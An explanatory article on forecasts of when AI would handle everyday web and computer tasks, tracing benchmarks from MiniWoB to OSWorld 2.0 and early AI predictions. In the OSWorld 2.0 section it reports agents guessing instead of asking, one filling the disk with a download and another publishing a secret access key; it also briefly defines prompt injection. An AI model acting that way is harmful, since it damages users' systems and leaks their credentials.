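# Forecasts of when AI would do everyday tasks such as web browsing, and how expert and public timelines compare

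## What counts as AI being able to do an everyday task, and how is a forecast of it scored?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated ability. The best-known timelines concern machines that match people at every kind of work, but forecasters have also put dates on everyday tasks such as looking things up, filling in forms, shopping, booking travel and doing taxes. People now do much of this on websites. Web agents are AI programs that attempt such tasks there by reading web pages and clicking, typing and scrolling. Computer use is the broader ability to operate desktop programs, files and websites as a person does.

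Checking an old forecast against events requires a rule for what counts as AI doing the task and a way to measure how far off the forecast was. The choice of rule can change the result by years.

### Four readings of one forecast

The hypothetical forecast "AI will book a flight by 2025" has at least four reasonable readings, even if "by 2025" means by the last day of that year.

| Reading | What has to happen | Met by the end of 2025? |
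|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An AI system books a flight once | Yes |
| Most attempts | It succeeds more than half the time on a fixed set of tasks | Yes for finding a flight, unproven for buying one |
| Unfamiliar sites | It succeeds more than half the time on sites nobody prepared it for, without help | Very probably not |
| Wide use | Many travellers book this way | No |

*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) provided a partial demonstration. Its agent learned to fill in a flight-search form taken from Alaska Airlines' mobile site. The form had six or seven fields and needed at least 11 actions, and an agent clicking at random had less than a 10⁻²⁰ chance of earning any credit. After learning from ten examples of the task being done, the agent averaged 0.86 on a harder version of the form, where a score of 1 means every field was correct.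 But the researchers had moved the page onto their own test system and replaced the airline's server with a short script, so the agent could not buy a real ticket.

Demonstrations can also stop before payment. In 2023 the startup HyperWrite showed a reporter its browser agent starting a pizza order on the Domino's site, but the demonstration ended before the step for entering a card number, according to VentureBeat's *HyperWrite unveils breakthrough AI agent that can surf the web*. Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI turns searches to sales* describes a completed purchase. In mid-October, apparently in 2025, its reporter had Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant, complete a booking on Southwest's site after the reporter had picked the flight and logged in. This booking counts if a forecast requires only a demonstration, but not under any stricter reading.

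One success doesn't show how the next attempt will go, so researchers test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The WebVoyager benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Booking.com and Google Flights. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper by the developers of the agent of that name, reports that the agent succeeded on 97.1% of them, and OpenAI reported 87% for its agent Operator. By those figures, AI was well above the "most attempts" threshold.

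Scores fall under stricter rules. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the benchmark in *Emergence WebVoyager*. They tied each task to one named website, refreshed the expired dates, allowed a second try only after an external problem such as an outage, and had two people judge every result. Operator scored 68.6% overall and 35% on Booking.com. Some of the drop comes from harder tasks, because they also replaced questions that a language model could answer from memory. Their audit also found that the instructions for one original task said to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, although the agent only had to find one. High WebVoyager scores are therefore evidence that agents can search but only weak evidence that they can buy, which is a bigger problem for judging the flight forecast than the lower scores are.

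Even the same agent's score depends on which tasks are counted. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that one agent scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on the 536 left after the researchers removed tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from their network.

"Most" is a low standard for travel. The industry publication Skift points out that an agent with 80% accuracy is good enough for buying a $30 trinket, but that failing one time in five is unacceptable when booking a family's only holiday of the year for $7,000. Analysts cited by Michigan Public (2024) similarly worried that an assistant might buy the wrong nonrefundable ticket.

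The forecast holds up poorly on unfamiliar sites. In *FP-Agent* (2026), every agent completed the task on a flight-booking page that the researchers had built, typically within three minutes. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 153 everyday tasks, such as placing orders, making reservations and filing applications, across 144 live platforms. The researchers' software blocked only the last request, such as the one that would have placed an order. A judging model then compared each attempt with a person's completed run. The best AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 33.3% of tasks. The best travel score was 30.8%, or four successes if, as the percentages imply, the category has only 13 tasks. Sixty-eight of the 153 tasks went unsolved by any model.

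Many of those failures had little to do with understanding the page. Anti-bot systems blocked some agents, and six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation but did not press the button. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes more generally that failures on live sites mix the agent's limitations with the site's restrictions. The difference may not matter to someone waiting for a ticket, but a forecaster who was predicting machine ability could fairly say that a blocked agent does not count against the forecast.

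Zhang and colleagues tested all eight models with the same browser controls, and the models might have done better with other software. Newer models have also been released since. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer-use tasks, although this test doesn't measure performance on live booking sites. Newer models hardly matter for a 2025 deadline. If the models of spring 2026 failed on two thirds of such tasks, those of December 2025 are unlikely to have managed most of them. *WebRetriever* (2026) also reports a low success rate, with human judges passing 21.1% of attempts at basic navigation across a large and varied set of websites.

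Wide use had barely begun by the deadline. In late November 2025, *What is agentic AI* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted by the Oman Observer, said Expedia, Google, Kayak and Priceline were experimenting with booking agents or rolling them out, and that a bot "may soon" be booking the reader's holiday. The travel research firm TNMT treats whether travellers will trust such agents as an open question for the 2030s.

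*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, also separates when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in products and when it has a measurable effect on society. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effect, so two people can give dates fifteen years apart and both be right.

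### Scoring a forecast

Resolution means deciding, by a stated rule, how a forecast turned out. When nobody has written the rule down, people can disagree about the result. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that within three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. jessicata, who collects and judges AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked this false "in the relevant sense" and refused to count lines of code. A commenter replied that lines were a fairly natural measure and probably the one Amodei meant.

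A forecast is easier to score against a number, but that number can later be revised. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, covers a survey that asked people to forecast the best score AI would reach by the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a benchmark of short computer-use tasks. The median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

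A median forecast is the middle answer of a group: half the people gave a lower or earlier value and half a higher or later one. It locates the group without showing how sure anyone in it was. For that, each person has to attach probabilities to dates. The 50% year is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for instance, gave 2028 for AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts, emailing people for missing invoices and sending off the form. (Wording has some influence here. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found modest evidence that people give later dates when asked how likely an event is by a set year than when asked to name the year themselves.)

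An 80% interval shows how widely a forecast is spread. If a forecaster gives the flight booking a 10% chance of having happened by 2022, 50% by 2025 and 90% by 2035, the 80% interval runs from 2022 to 2035. There is a 10% chance that it happens before the interval and a 10% chance that it has not happened by 2035.

Once the event has happened, the simplest measure of error is a subtraction:

error = forecast year − year the task was met

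A positive error means AI did the task earlier than forecast, and a negative error means it did so later. For the 2025 flight forecast, the error is 0 if Travel Weekly's booking counts as doing the task, or +7 under a generous reading that accepts the form-filling of 2018. Under the "unfamiliar sites" and "wide use" readings, AI had still not done the task by the end of 2025, so the error is at best −1 and becomes more negative with each further year that passes before AI does it.

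A forecast can be only partly scored before its date arrives. It can be shown to be too late at any time, if AI does the task early, but it can't be shown to be too early until the date passes. If an AI system did Patel's taxes to his standard this year, 2026, his forecast would be two years too late, a final error of +2. If none does, we would learn little about his forecast, because he never said it would happen this soon. One forecaster on jessicata's list, who had given about a 75% chance that a new kind of language model would appear before February 2026, wrote in to make clear that the prediction had not expired yet. In the meantime, a judge can check the probabilities a forecaster gave to earlier years. For example, a 40% chance assigned to 2026 can be tested when that year ends.

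A single 50% forecast is safe even after its date. Should 2028 pass without the tax-filing system, Patel can answer that he gave it even odds, and he could say the same had it arrived. The logarithmic score, a common way of marking forecasts, makes this exact. For a yes-or-no event, let *p* be the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened, and compare it with a coin flip:

score = ln(*p* / 0.5)

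A forecast of 90% scores +0.59 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0 either way. Forecasts of dates and quantities are scored similarly, but against an even spread over all the possible answers instead of a coin flip. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, examined predictions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that about 70% of them beat that even spread.

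Testing a forecaster's 50% forecasts requires many of them. Suppose a forecaster names the year by which each of twenty events has a 50% chance of happening, and only three happen in time. If the stated chances were right and the events were independent, the odds of a result that poor would be roughly 1 in 800. But events in AI are rarely independent. One better model can make flight booking, shopping and form-filling possible in the same month, so twenty forecasts may provide only as much evidence as four or five independent ones.

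Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen, and about 80% of their 80% intervals contain the true value. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 85.8% of the intervals for OSWorld contained the result, though that count may predate the result's correction to 72.6%. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, the share was 57.7%. Across all seven questions for which people could give intervals, about 77% of 906 intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected from good calibration. This is weaker evidence than 906 independent forecasts would provide, because everyone was forecasting the same seven outcomes in the same year, and one surprise in revenue made dozens of people's intervals miss.

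### Whose forecasts, and which ones get recorded

Four groups supply most of the timelines that people compare. One is AI researchers, who know the technology first-hand but, as Sarma and colleagues note, have no track record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive, since it hasn't yet. Another is people who follow AI closely, a less clearly defined group. The 421 people who took the survey on 2025 came to it mainly through X and a newsletter. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

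Superforecasters are people selected for their strong records in past forecasting tournaments, mainly on short-range political and economic questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which discusses a long tournament on risks to humanity, finds limited evidence that their skill carries over to technology. "The public" means people pollsters choose regardless of what they know about AI.

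Besides surveys of these groups, the record includes many quotations from books, interviews and posts, which are a skewed sample. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) explains why. People tend to announce views they think others do not share. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print it. People who are hopeful about a field are also more likely to join it and become its experts.

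The results also depend on whose predictions are counted. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires passing for human in conversation. An early collection of AI predictions included Kurzweil's side as a forecast but left out Kapor's "no". Such omissions can happen even when the person collecting forecasts is careful. Suppose ten writers are each planning a book about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others will write about something else, so a collection drawn from their books will miss them.

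Surveys have less selection bias than public statements, since everyone gets the same question and a person who doesn't expect human-level AI before 2100 can answer as easily as anyone else. AI Impacts estimated very roughly that the dates given in public statements are less than a decade earlier than those in surveys.

The same skew may appear in forecasts for 2025. Most of the predictions about that year that jessicata judged had overestimated AI, but she warned that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive things. The survey respondents, who answered a fixed list of questions about the same year, underestimated AI on two of them. They guessed too low on OSWorld and expected the three companies' revenue to reach $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The comparison is loose because the questions differed, but someone who read only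 the quotations would conclude that people who watch AI expect too much of it.

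## When did AI systems learn to use the web?

AI systems could answer questions by searching the web in 2021, and by early 2026 the best of them had passed the human score on a test of computer tasks that take about two minutes. In the latest published results, they still fail more than half the time on tasks that take a person an hour or more.

### How a web agent works

A web agent consists of an AI model and a program, often called a harness, that shows the model the screen and carries out its commands. In one task from OSWorld, the desktop benchmark in the forecasting survey, the agent must find the cars available at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month and sort them by number of seats. The harness gives the model this instruction and access to a computer with the car-hire site already open.

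The harness first sends the model a view of the page. This may be a screenshot or text, such as the accessibility tree, a list of the page's buttons, fields and labels that screen readers for blind people also use. The model then chooses an action. In OSWorld, it writes a short piece of Python that moves the mouse or presses keys, for example to click on the pick-up box. The harness runs the code and sends back a new view of the screen. If the click opened a list of airports, the model can choose Logan next. If the click missed, the screen will not have changed, and the model has to detect this and try again.

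This cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or reaches its step limit. The model may also stop to ask the user a question. In 2026 Google built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes an optional setting that requires the user's confirmation before sensitive or irreversible actions. Another setting stops the agent when it detects a prompt injection, which is text planted on a page to give the agent new instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can send the user a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

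Small error rates add up over a loop like this. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can point to the right control in a screenshot of professional software, Astra scored 92.7% and OpenAI's previous model scored 76.9%. If ordinary pages were as hard as that test, Astra would get ten clicks in a row right about 47% of the time (0.927¹⁰), so even a very accurate agent has to notice its own mistakes.

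OSWorld's scoring program checks only the final state of the computer, not the steps the agent took. This check can be wrong. When Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark, it found that the car-hire task requires pick-up and return times of noon, which the instruction never mentions, so an agent could do exactly what the user wanted and still fail.

### From toy pages to real desktops, 2016 to 2024

The first widely used test for web agents was MiniWoB, a set of miniature web tasks that OpenAI released in December 2016 and that Shi, Karpathy and colleagues described the next year in *World of Bits*. Instead of real websites, it had roughly 100 tiny pages, each with one job, such as picking a date or filling in a short form, which the agent had seconds to do. The early agents were worse than people at most of these tasks. The researchers behind the 2018 flight-form agent later extended the set, and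 in 2022 Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind matched the average human score on the extended version, about 94%. They needed more than two million recorded human demonstrations. The pages were much simpler than a real shop's, and the skill did not carry over to websites in general.

OpenAI's WebGPT, published in December 2021, worked on the real web but could do much less. It was a version of the language model GPT-3 that used a text-only browser to search, follow links, scroll and copy passages, and then wrote an answer with references. It couldn't book or buy anything. On questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, human judges preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. December 2021 is a reasonable date for the first success of a forecast that AI would look things up for people.

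WebArena, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues introduced in July 2023, tested whether agents could take actions on websites in addition to reading them. HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* describes it as a set of realistic mock sites, including a shop, a forum and a site for managing code, that researchers host themselves. People completed about 78% of its 812 tasks, while the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed about 14%. The low score surprised people who had judged GPT-4 by conversation, because it could already write a good essay about how to return a purchase.

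In April 2024, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld, which extended the test to a whole Linux desktop. Its tasks include adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet. College students, the human baseline, took a median of two minutes per task and completed about 72% of the tasks, while the best AI system completed about 12%. Epoch AI notes that the median task needs six actions and that about 5% need more than 50. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to say so.

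### Products, and the human score on short tasks

Companies began selling AI systems that could use the web while those systems still failed most tasks on the OSWorld benchmark. In October 2024 Anthropic released a trial version of computer use for developers, with a model that scored 22% on OSWorld when allowed enough steps. On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which scored 38% on the same benchmark, to American subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's ability to use websites with a tool for long research tasks. Perplexity's Comet browser came out the same month, and OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, came out in October.

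ChatGPT agent was much better at finding information than at operating a computer. It scored 69% on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are on the web but very hard to find. People given up to two hours per question solved fewer than a third. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on the same test.

On short computer tasks, the human score fell within a few months. XLANG Lab released a repaired version of its benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025, and began running other people's agents itself. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results by a company that makes web agents, shows a best score of 56.0% at the end of July 2025. There are at least four candidates for the date on which AI passed the human figure of 72.4%:

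| Date | System | Score | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Simular's Agent S3 | 72.6% | Ten attempts at each task, with one chosen |
| 25 February 2026 | Lenovo's HIPPO Agent | 74.5% | One attempt, with extra software around the model |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 75% | Reported by OpenAI |
| 20 April 2026 | H Company's Holo3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 | 80.4% and 73.1% | Models without extra software, official results |

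The March figure comes from Future Humanism (2026), and the others come from the official results. The case for December is weak because a lead of 0.2 points is less than one task out of 361, and Simular's agent scored 66.0% when it had only one attempt. Ten attempts do no harm on a test computer that resets each time, but on a real booking site they could result in ten bookings. February is a better date for most forecasts, because a user who wants a spreadsheet fixed has no reason to care whether the skill came from the model or the software around it.

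The human score of 72% is uncertain because the students took the original 2024 test, and some of their failures were probably due to faulty tasks that XLANG Lab has since repaired. People would probably score higher on the repaired version, which would move the date later. It wouldn't move much, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% by August 2026 and an agent from Intelligence Indeed had reached 90.2%. Epoch AI had judged about 10% of the tasks too faulty to count. If a similar share is still faulty, the leading systems have almost nothing left to gain on this test.

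Results on live websites are more mixed. In June 2026 Browser Use, a company that makes open-source agent software, tested Claude Fable 5 on 100 tasks that involved searching, filling in forms and combining information from several sites. Its report, *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, gives a success rate of 80% at an average cost of $5.81 a task. That spring, Zhang and colleagues had found that the best model completed 33.3% of tasks involving orders, reservations and applications. Fable 5 is a newer model, but Browser Use also chose the tasks and makes the software, so the results don't show how much web agents improved between the two tests.

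### Tasks that take a person an hour

In June 2026, after AI systems had scored highly on two-minute tasks, XLANG Lab published a much harder test to check whether computer use was nearly solved. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the median task in the first OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the first OSWorld. A tool call is a single command, such as a click or a line typed into a terminal.

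XLANG Lab wanted long tasks in which one step depends on another, rather than small jobs strung together as in an earlier benchmark. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read a guide to the claims system, then find the receipts and e-tickets in an email account and match them to charges on a bank statement. The form also requires personal details that appear only in an old claim. While the agent is working, a new email may arrive that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so at one point the agent should stop and ask the user, who is played by another AI model. Other tasks use mock sites for insurance claims and visa applications.

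The researchers check the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints, such as whether a form holds the right amount, and report two scores. The partial score is the weighted average of credit across these checkpoints. Full completion is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint. At launch, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of tasks.

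Some arithmetic helps with the gap between those two numbers. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints with probability *p*, and each result were independent of the others, then

chance of full completion = *p*²⁷

The agent would finish 25% of its tasks with *p* at 0.95 and half with *p* at 0.975. It would finish fewer than one task in ten million with *p* at 0.548, the partial score at launch. Opus 4.8 finished one in five, so its errors were far from independent. It did some tasks perfectly and got badly stuck on others, which is better for a user than the same number of errors spread evenly across all tasks.

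If an AI only partly completes an expense claim, the user still has work to do, and a claim with the wrong amount may be worse than no claim. The partial score is more informative for other work, such as a draft presentation, where the user can fix the last slide and still save an hour. A forecast that AI will do an errand on its own should generally be judged by full completion, while a forecast that AI will help with it can be judged by the partial score.

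Success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No plotted model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. Length was only part of the explanation, because agents often failed at tasks that people found easy.

The agents could generally click the right button and write working code. They went wrong by losing track of a condition in the instructions or missing a message that arrived halfway through, and they often guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their actions on recovering from or repairing mistakes. Some agents also did damage. One noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. Another published a project along with a secret access key.

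These agents are also expensive enough that many people would rather do the 1.6 hours of paperwork themselves. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks, 13.0%, but cost only about $25.50 per attempt, or roughly $200 per completed task.

Scores rose quickly over the summer. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives the highest scores of both kinds, with a partial score of 77.9% and full completion of 41.7%. GPT-6 Astra's partial score, from the same month, was 72.6%, but it covers only the tasks that work without internet access, and OpenAI did not publish a full-completion rate with it. OpenAI also estimated that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, less than half the time a person needs. Simular also reported 72.6% in December 2025, but that score isn't comparable because it was for full completion of much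 shorter tasks.

Fable 5.1's lead over Astra may not be real, because Anthropic tested its models after correcting some of the tasks and scoring programs. It warns against comparing the results with those from earlier releases. Several groups have tested Claude Opus 5, so its scores give some idea of the effect. Its partial score was 75.4% in Anthropic's run but 70.2% when the benchmark's developers ran it on the offline tasks, a difference about as large as Fable 5.1's lead. Its full-completion rate was 39.6% in Anthropic's run, but Steel.dev, a leaderboard that collects published results, lists 31.4% from a run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark. If Snorkel's number is closer to what Opus 5 would have scored in June, changed conditions account for around eight of the 19 points between Opus 5 and the launch record. The remaining 11 would still be a large improvement for three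 months.

Excluding Anthropic's own tests, the highest full-completion rate on Steel.dev's list in late November was 32.0%, which Meta reported for its model Muse Spark 1.3. All of these numbers may already be out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced new models on 9 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

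*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a third test, falls between the two OSWorlds in difficulty. Its tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones, and it includes programs and versions of Linux that the original left out. Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on the original. A drop of only 7.7 points on moderately longer tasks with different software suggests that the training of these models has not been narrowly fitted to OSWorld.

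### Why the scores do not form one line

OSWorld scores rose from 12% in 2024 to 90% in 2026. AI agents did improve, but the scores aren't a reliable measure of how fast, because the test changed during that period. Epoch AI found that the July 2025 release altered most of the instructions and scoring programs, and that XLANG Lab changed about another 10% of the instructions afterwards. Repairing a task that no agent could pass can raise later scores even if the agents haven't improved. Scores can also be lower after repairs. OpenAI reported 38% for Operator in January 2025, but the same line of models scored between 26% and 31% in the official July runs.

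Those July runs allowed the agent different numbers of steps, which can change the score considerably. In official results with the same date, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. A graph that joined one developer's 15-step score to another's 100-step score could therefore show 20 points of progress where there was none. Scores for the same model can also differ between sources. The Decoder lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 78.4%, which is above the human score, while the official run has it at 72.1%, which is below.

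About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live web pages. One is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend on TripAdvisor. The scoring program looks for the answer at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. Scores can therefore fall over time even if agents stay the same. OSWorld 2.0 avoids most of this problem by copying 31 websites onto the researchers' own servers. The copies keep the test stable, but they lack the anti-bot systems that stopped some agents on real sites.

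Another problem is that agents can do much of the work without the graphical interface, meaning the windows, menus and buttons a person would use. Epoch AI estimated that an agent can complete about 15% of OSWorld tasks using only terminal commands, and that for another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. One task is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a person would do by dragging and pasting but a model can do with a few lines of Python. Newer agents often work this way. In OSWorld 2.0, 78% of GPT-5.5's actions used code, files or direct requests to other software, while Opus 4.7 divided its actions about equally between these and the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that adds terminal commands to the usual clicks and keystrokes, so its results are not comparable with those of agents that can only use the screen.

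Whether this counts as cheating depends on the forecast. If the forecast was that AI would tidy spreadsheets, using a script should count. But customers can't run code on an airline's booking page, so a score earned partly through code overstates how well an agent would do there. The rise in OSWorld scores is therefore better evidence about office work than about shopping and travel.

Unclear instructions also add noise. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed over what it meant to "align" a text box on a slide, and they couldn't tell which list of films another task referred to. An agent that guesses the intended meaning more often will score higher without being any better at using a computer, although people would probably value that ability in an assistant too.

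The safest comparisons are between AI and people on the same version of a test, or between two models that the same group ran under the same conditions. Of the rows below, only those that share a test and a scoring method are even roughly comparable.

| Date | Test and system | Human result | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MiniWoB, about 100 miniature web tasks | About 94% on the extended set | Below people on most tasks |
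| December 2021 | WebGPT, answering questions with a text browser | Answers by people with the same browser | Preferred 56% of the time |
| 2022 | Extended MiniWoB, DeepMind's agent | About 94% | About equal |
| July 2023 | WebArena, 812 tasks on mock websites | 78% | 14% |
| April 2024 | OSWorld, 369 short desktop tasks | 72% | 12% |
| October 2024 | OSWorld, Anthropic's computer use | 72% | 22% |
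| January 2025 | OSWorld, OpenAI's Operator | 72% | 38% |
| July 2025 | BrowseComp, ChatGPT agent | Under one third | 69% |
| July 2025 | OSWorld-Verified, best official result | 72% on the original test | 56.0% |
| December 2025 | OSWorld-Verified, ten attempts per task | 72% on the original test | 72.6% |
| February 2026 | OSWorld-Verified, one attempt per task | 72% on the original test | 74.5% |
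| July 2026 | OSWorld-Verified, best official result | 72% on the original test | 90.2% |
| June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, 108 long tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 | Median time 1.6 hours | 20.6% full, 54.8% partial |
| September 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, GPT-6 Astra | Median time 1.6 hours for the whole set | 72.6% partial |
| September 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 with Anthropic's corrections, Claude Fable 5.1 | Median time 1.6 hours before the corrections | 41.7% full, 77.9% partial |

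## What did people predict before 2016?

Few forecasts made before 2016 gave a date for when machines would do everyday tasks. In the 1960s, AI researchers predicted when machines would be able to do all of a person's work, which would have included these tasks. In the 1990s, researchers described software assistants in detail but usually didn't say when they would arrive. Most of the dates people did give were too early, often by decades.

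### Machines that could do any job

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces this prediction to 1960, which puts its deadline at 1980, although writers often date it to 1965. Simon was describing only what machines could do technically. He expected people to keep an economic advantage in work on rough ground, in some kinds of problem solving and in services that depend on meeting face to face.

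In the table, a negative error again means the forecast was too early. For tasks AI still hasn't done, the error shown assumes success by the end of 2026, so it is the smallest possible error.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Due | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | −30, counting Deep Blue's win in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | −46 at best |
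| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines take on all the hardest problems in science | 1978 | −48 at best |
| I. J. Good, 1970 | A machine far surpasses any person at all intellectual work | 1994, give or take ten years | −32 at best |

Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, kept changing his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. Between 1962 and 1970 his estimate for machines that outdo people moved from 1978 to 1994, or two years later for each calendar year. Forecasters as a group have also moved their dates later, though more slowly. In a companion article on AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) judged by eye from a chart of published forecasts that the median had moved later by about one year per calendar year.

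According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the early researchers behind the chess forecast believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and that the same principles would then carry over to other work. The principles didn't carry over, and twenty years after Deep Blue's win, learning programs were still worse than people at most of MiniWoB's miniature web tasks.

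Some famous forecasts from the period shouldn't count. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Other forecasts are too vague to score. A 1978 article reports John McCarthy as saying that domestic robots were five to 500 years away, so nobody can show that he was too optimistic until 2478. At a panel in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person, but he gave no year, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long they would have to wait.

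At least one early forecast held up. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within the next decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Today's web agents run on distant descendants of those networks, but they arrived well over twenty years later. Shannon also expected computers to eventually handle a large fraction of low-level decisions. That describes an assistant fairly well, but the forecast can't be scored because he gave no date.

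Researchers who were asked privately gave later dates than the ones who made headlines. In 1972 Donald Michie, an AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) instead gives 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. It labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably counts of people. If so, they roughly agree with Muehlhauser's percentages.

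Either way, the middle answer falls between 1992 and 2022. No system of 2022 plausibly had the general intelligence of an adult, so the median was too early by at least a few years and perhaps by more than thirty. The quarter or so who said 20 years or less were much further off. The respondents who said more than 50 years were right, but their answer had no upper limit, so it could hardly have been too early. The poll isn't a clean test of whether Simon and Good were unusual among their colleagues, because it came a decade later, after some public disappointments in the field. In 1966, for instance, an official American report found no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text.

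Michie's question also did not specify what the machine would be used for. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, used a better design for everyday tasks. They listed hypothetical AI products and asked specialists when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be sold commercially. Experts could therefore predict that a laboratory would have a working assistant years before shops sold one.

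After about 1973, few experts saw human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser notes that a later collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of it published between 1971 and 1992. The excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job such as configuring a computer order. In 1984, 37 years before WebGPT, *Fortune* called it a fantasy that such a program would gather and analyse information from many sources and then offer advice, and said this was "years and years away".

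### Software agents in the 1990s

Around 1994 the computing press adopted the word "agent" for software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Two articles published that year became standard references. Pattie Maes of MIT proposed assistants that would watch a person work, learn their habits and take over some of their tasks. Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld described a "softbot", or software robot, that served as an interface to the internet.

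Nwana and Ndumu (1999), in *A perspective on software agents research*, give no deadline for either proposal, so there is no forecast error to compute. Their review, written at the laboratories of the telephone company BT, describes how far the ideas had got after five years. Maes's assistant would have needed to know the software, the user, the common mistakes and the ways to help with them. Nwana and Ndumu thought a model of the user might not be worth building for a simple task, but that the assistant couldn't help much with a complicated task unless the model was very deep. By 1999, they thought, researchers had quietly settled for programs that recommended films, CDs and books. The softbot was arguably still the state of the art, and virtually no system could handle a request such as "On what date in February did I have lunch with John?"

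Market analysts were more willing to name years. Nwana (1996), in *Software agents*, collects two such forecasts:

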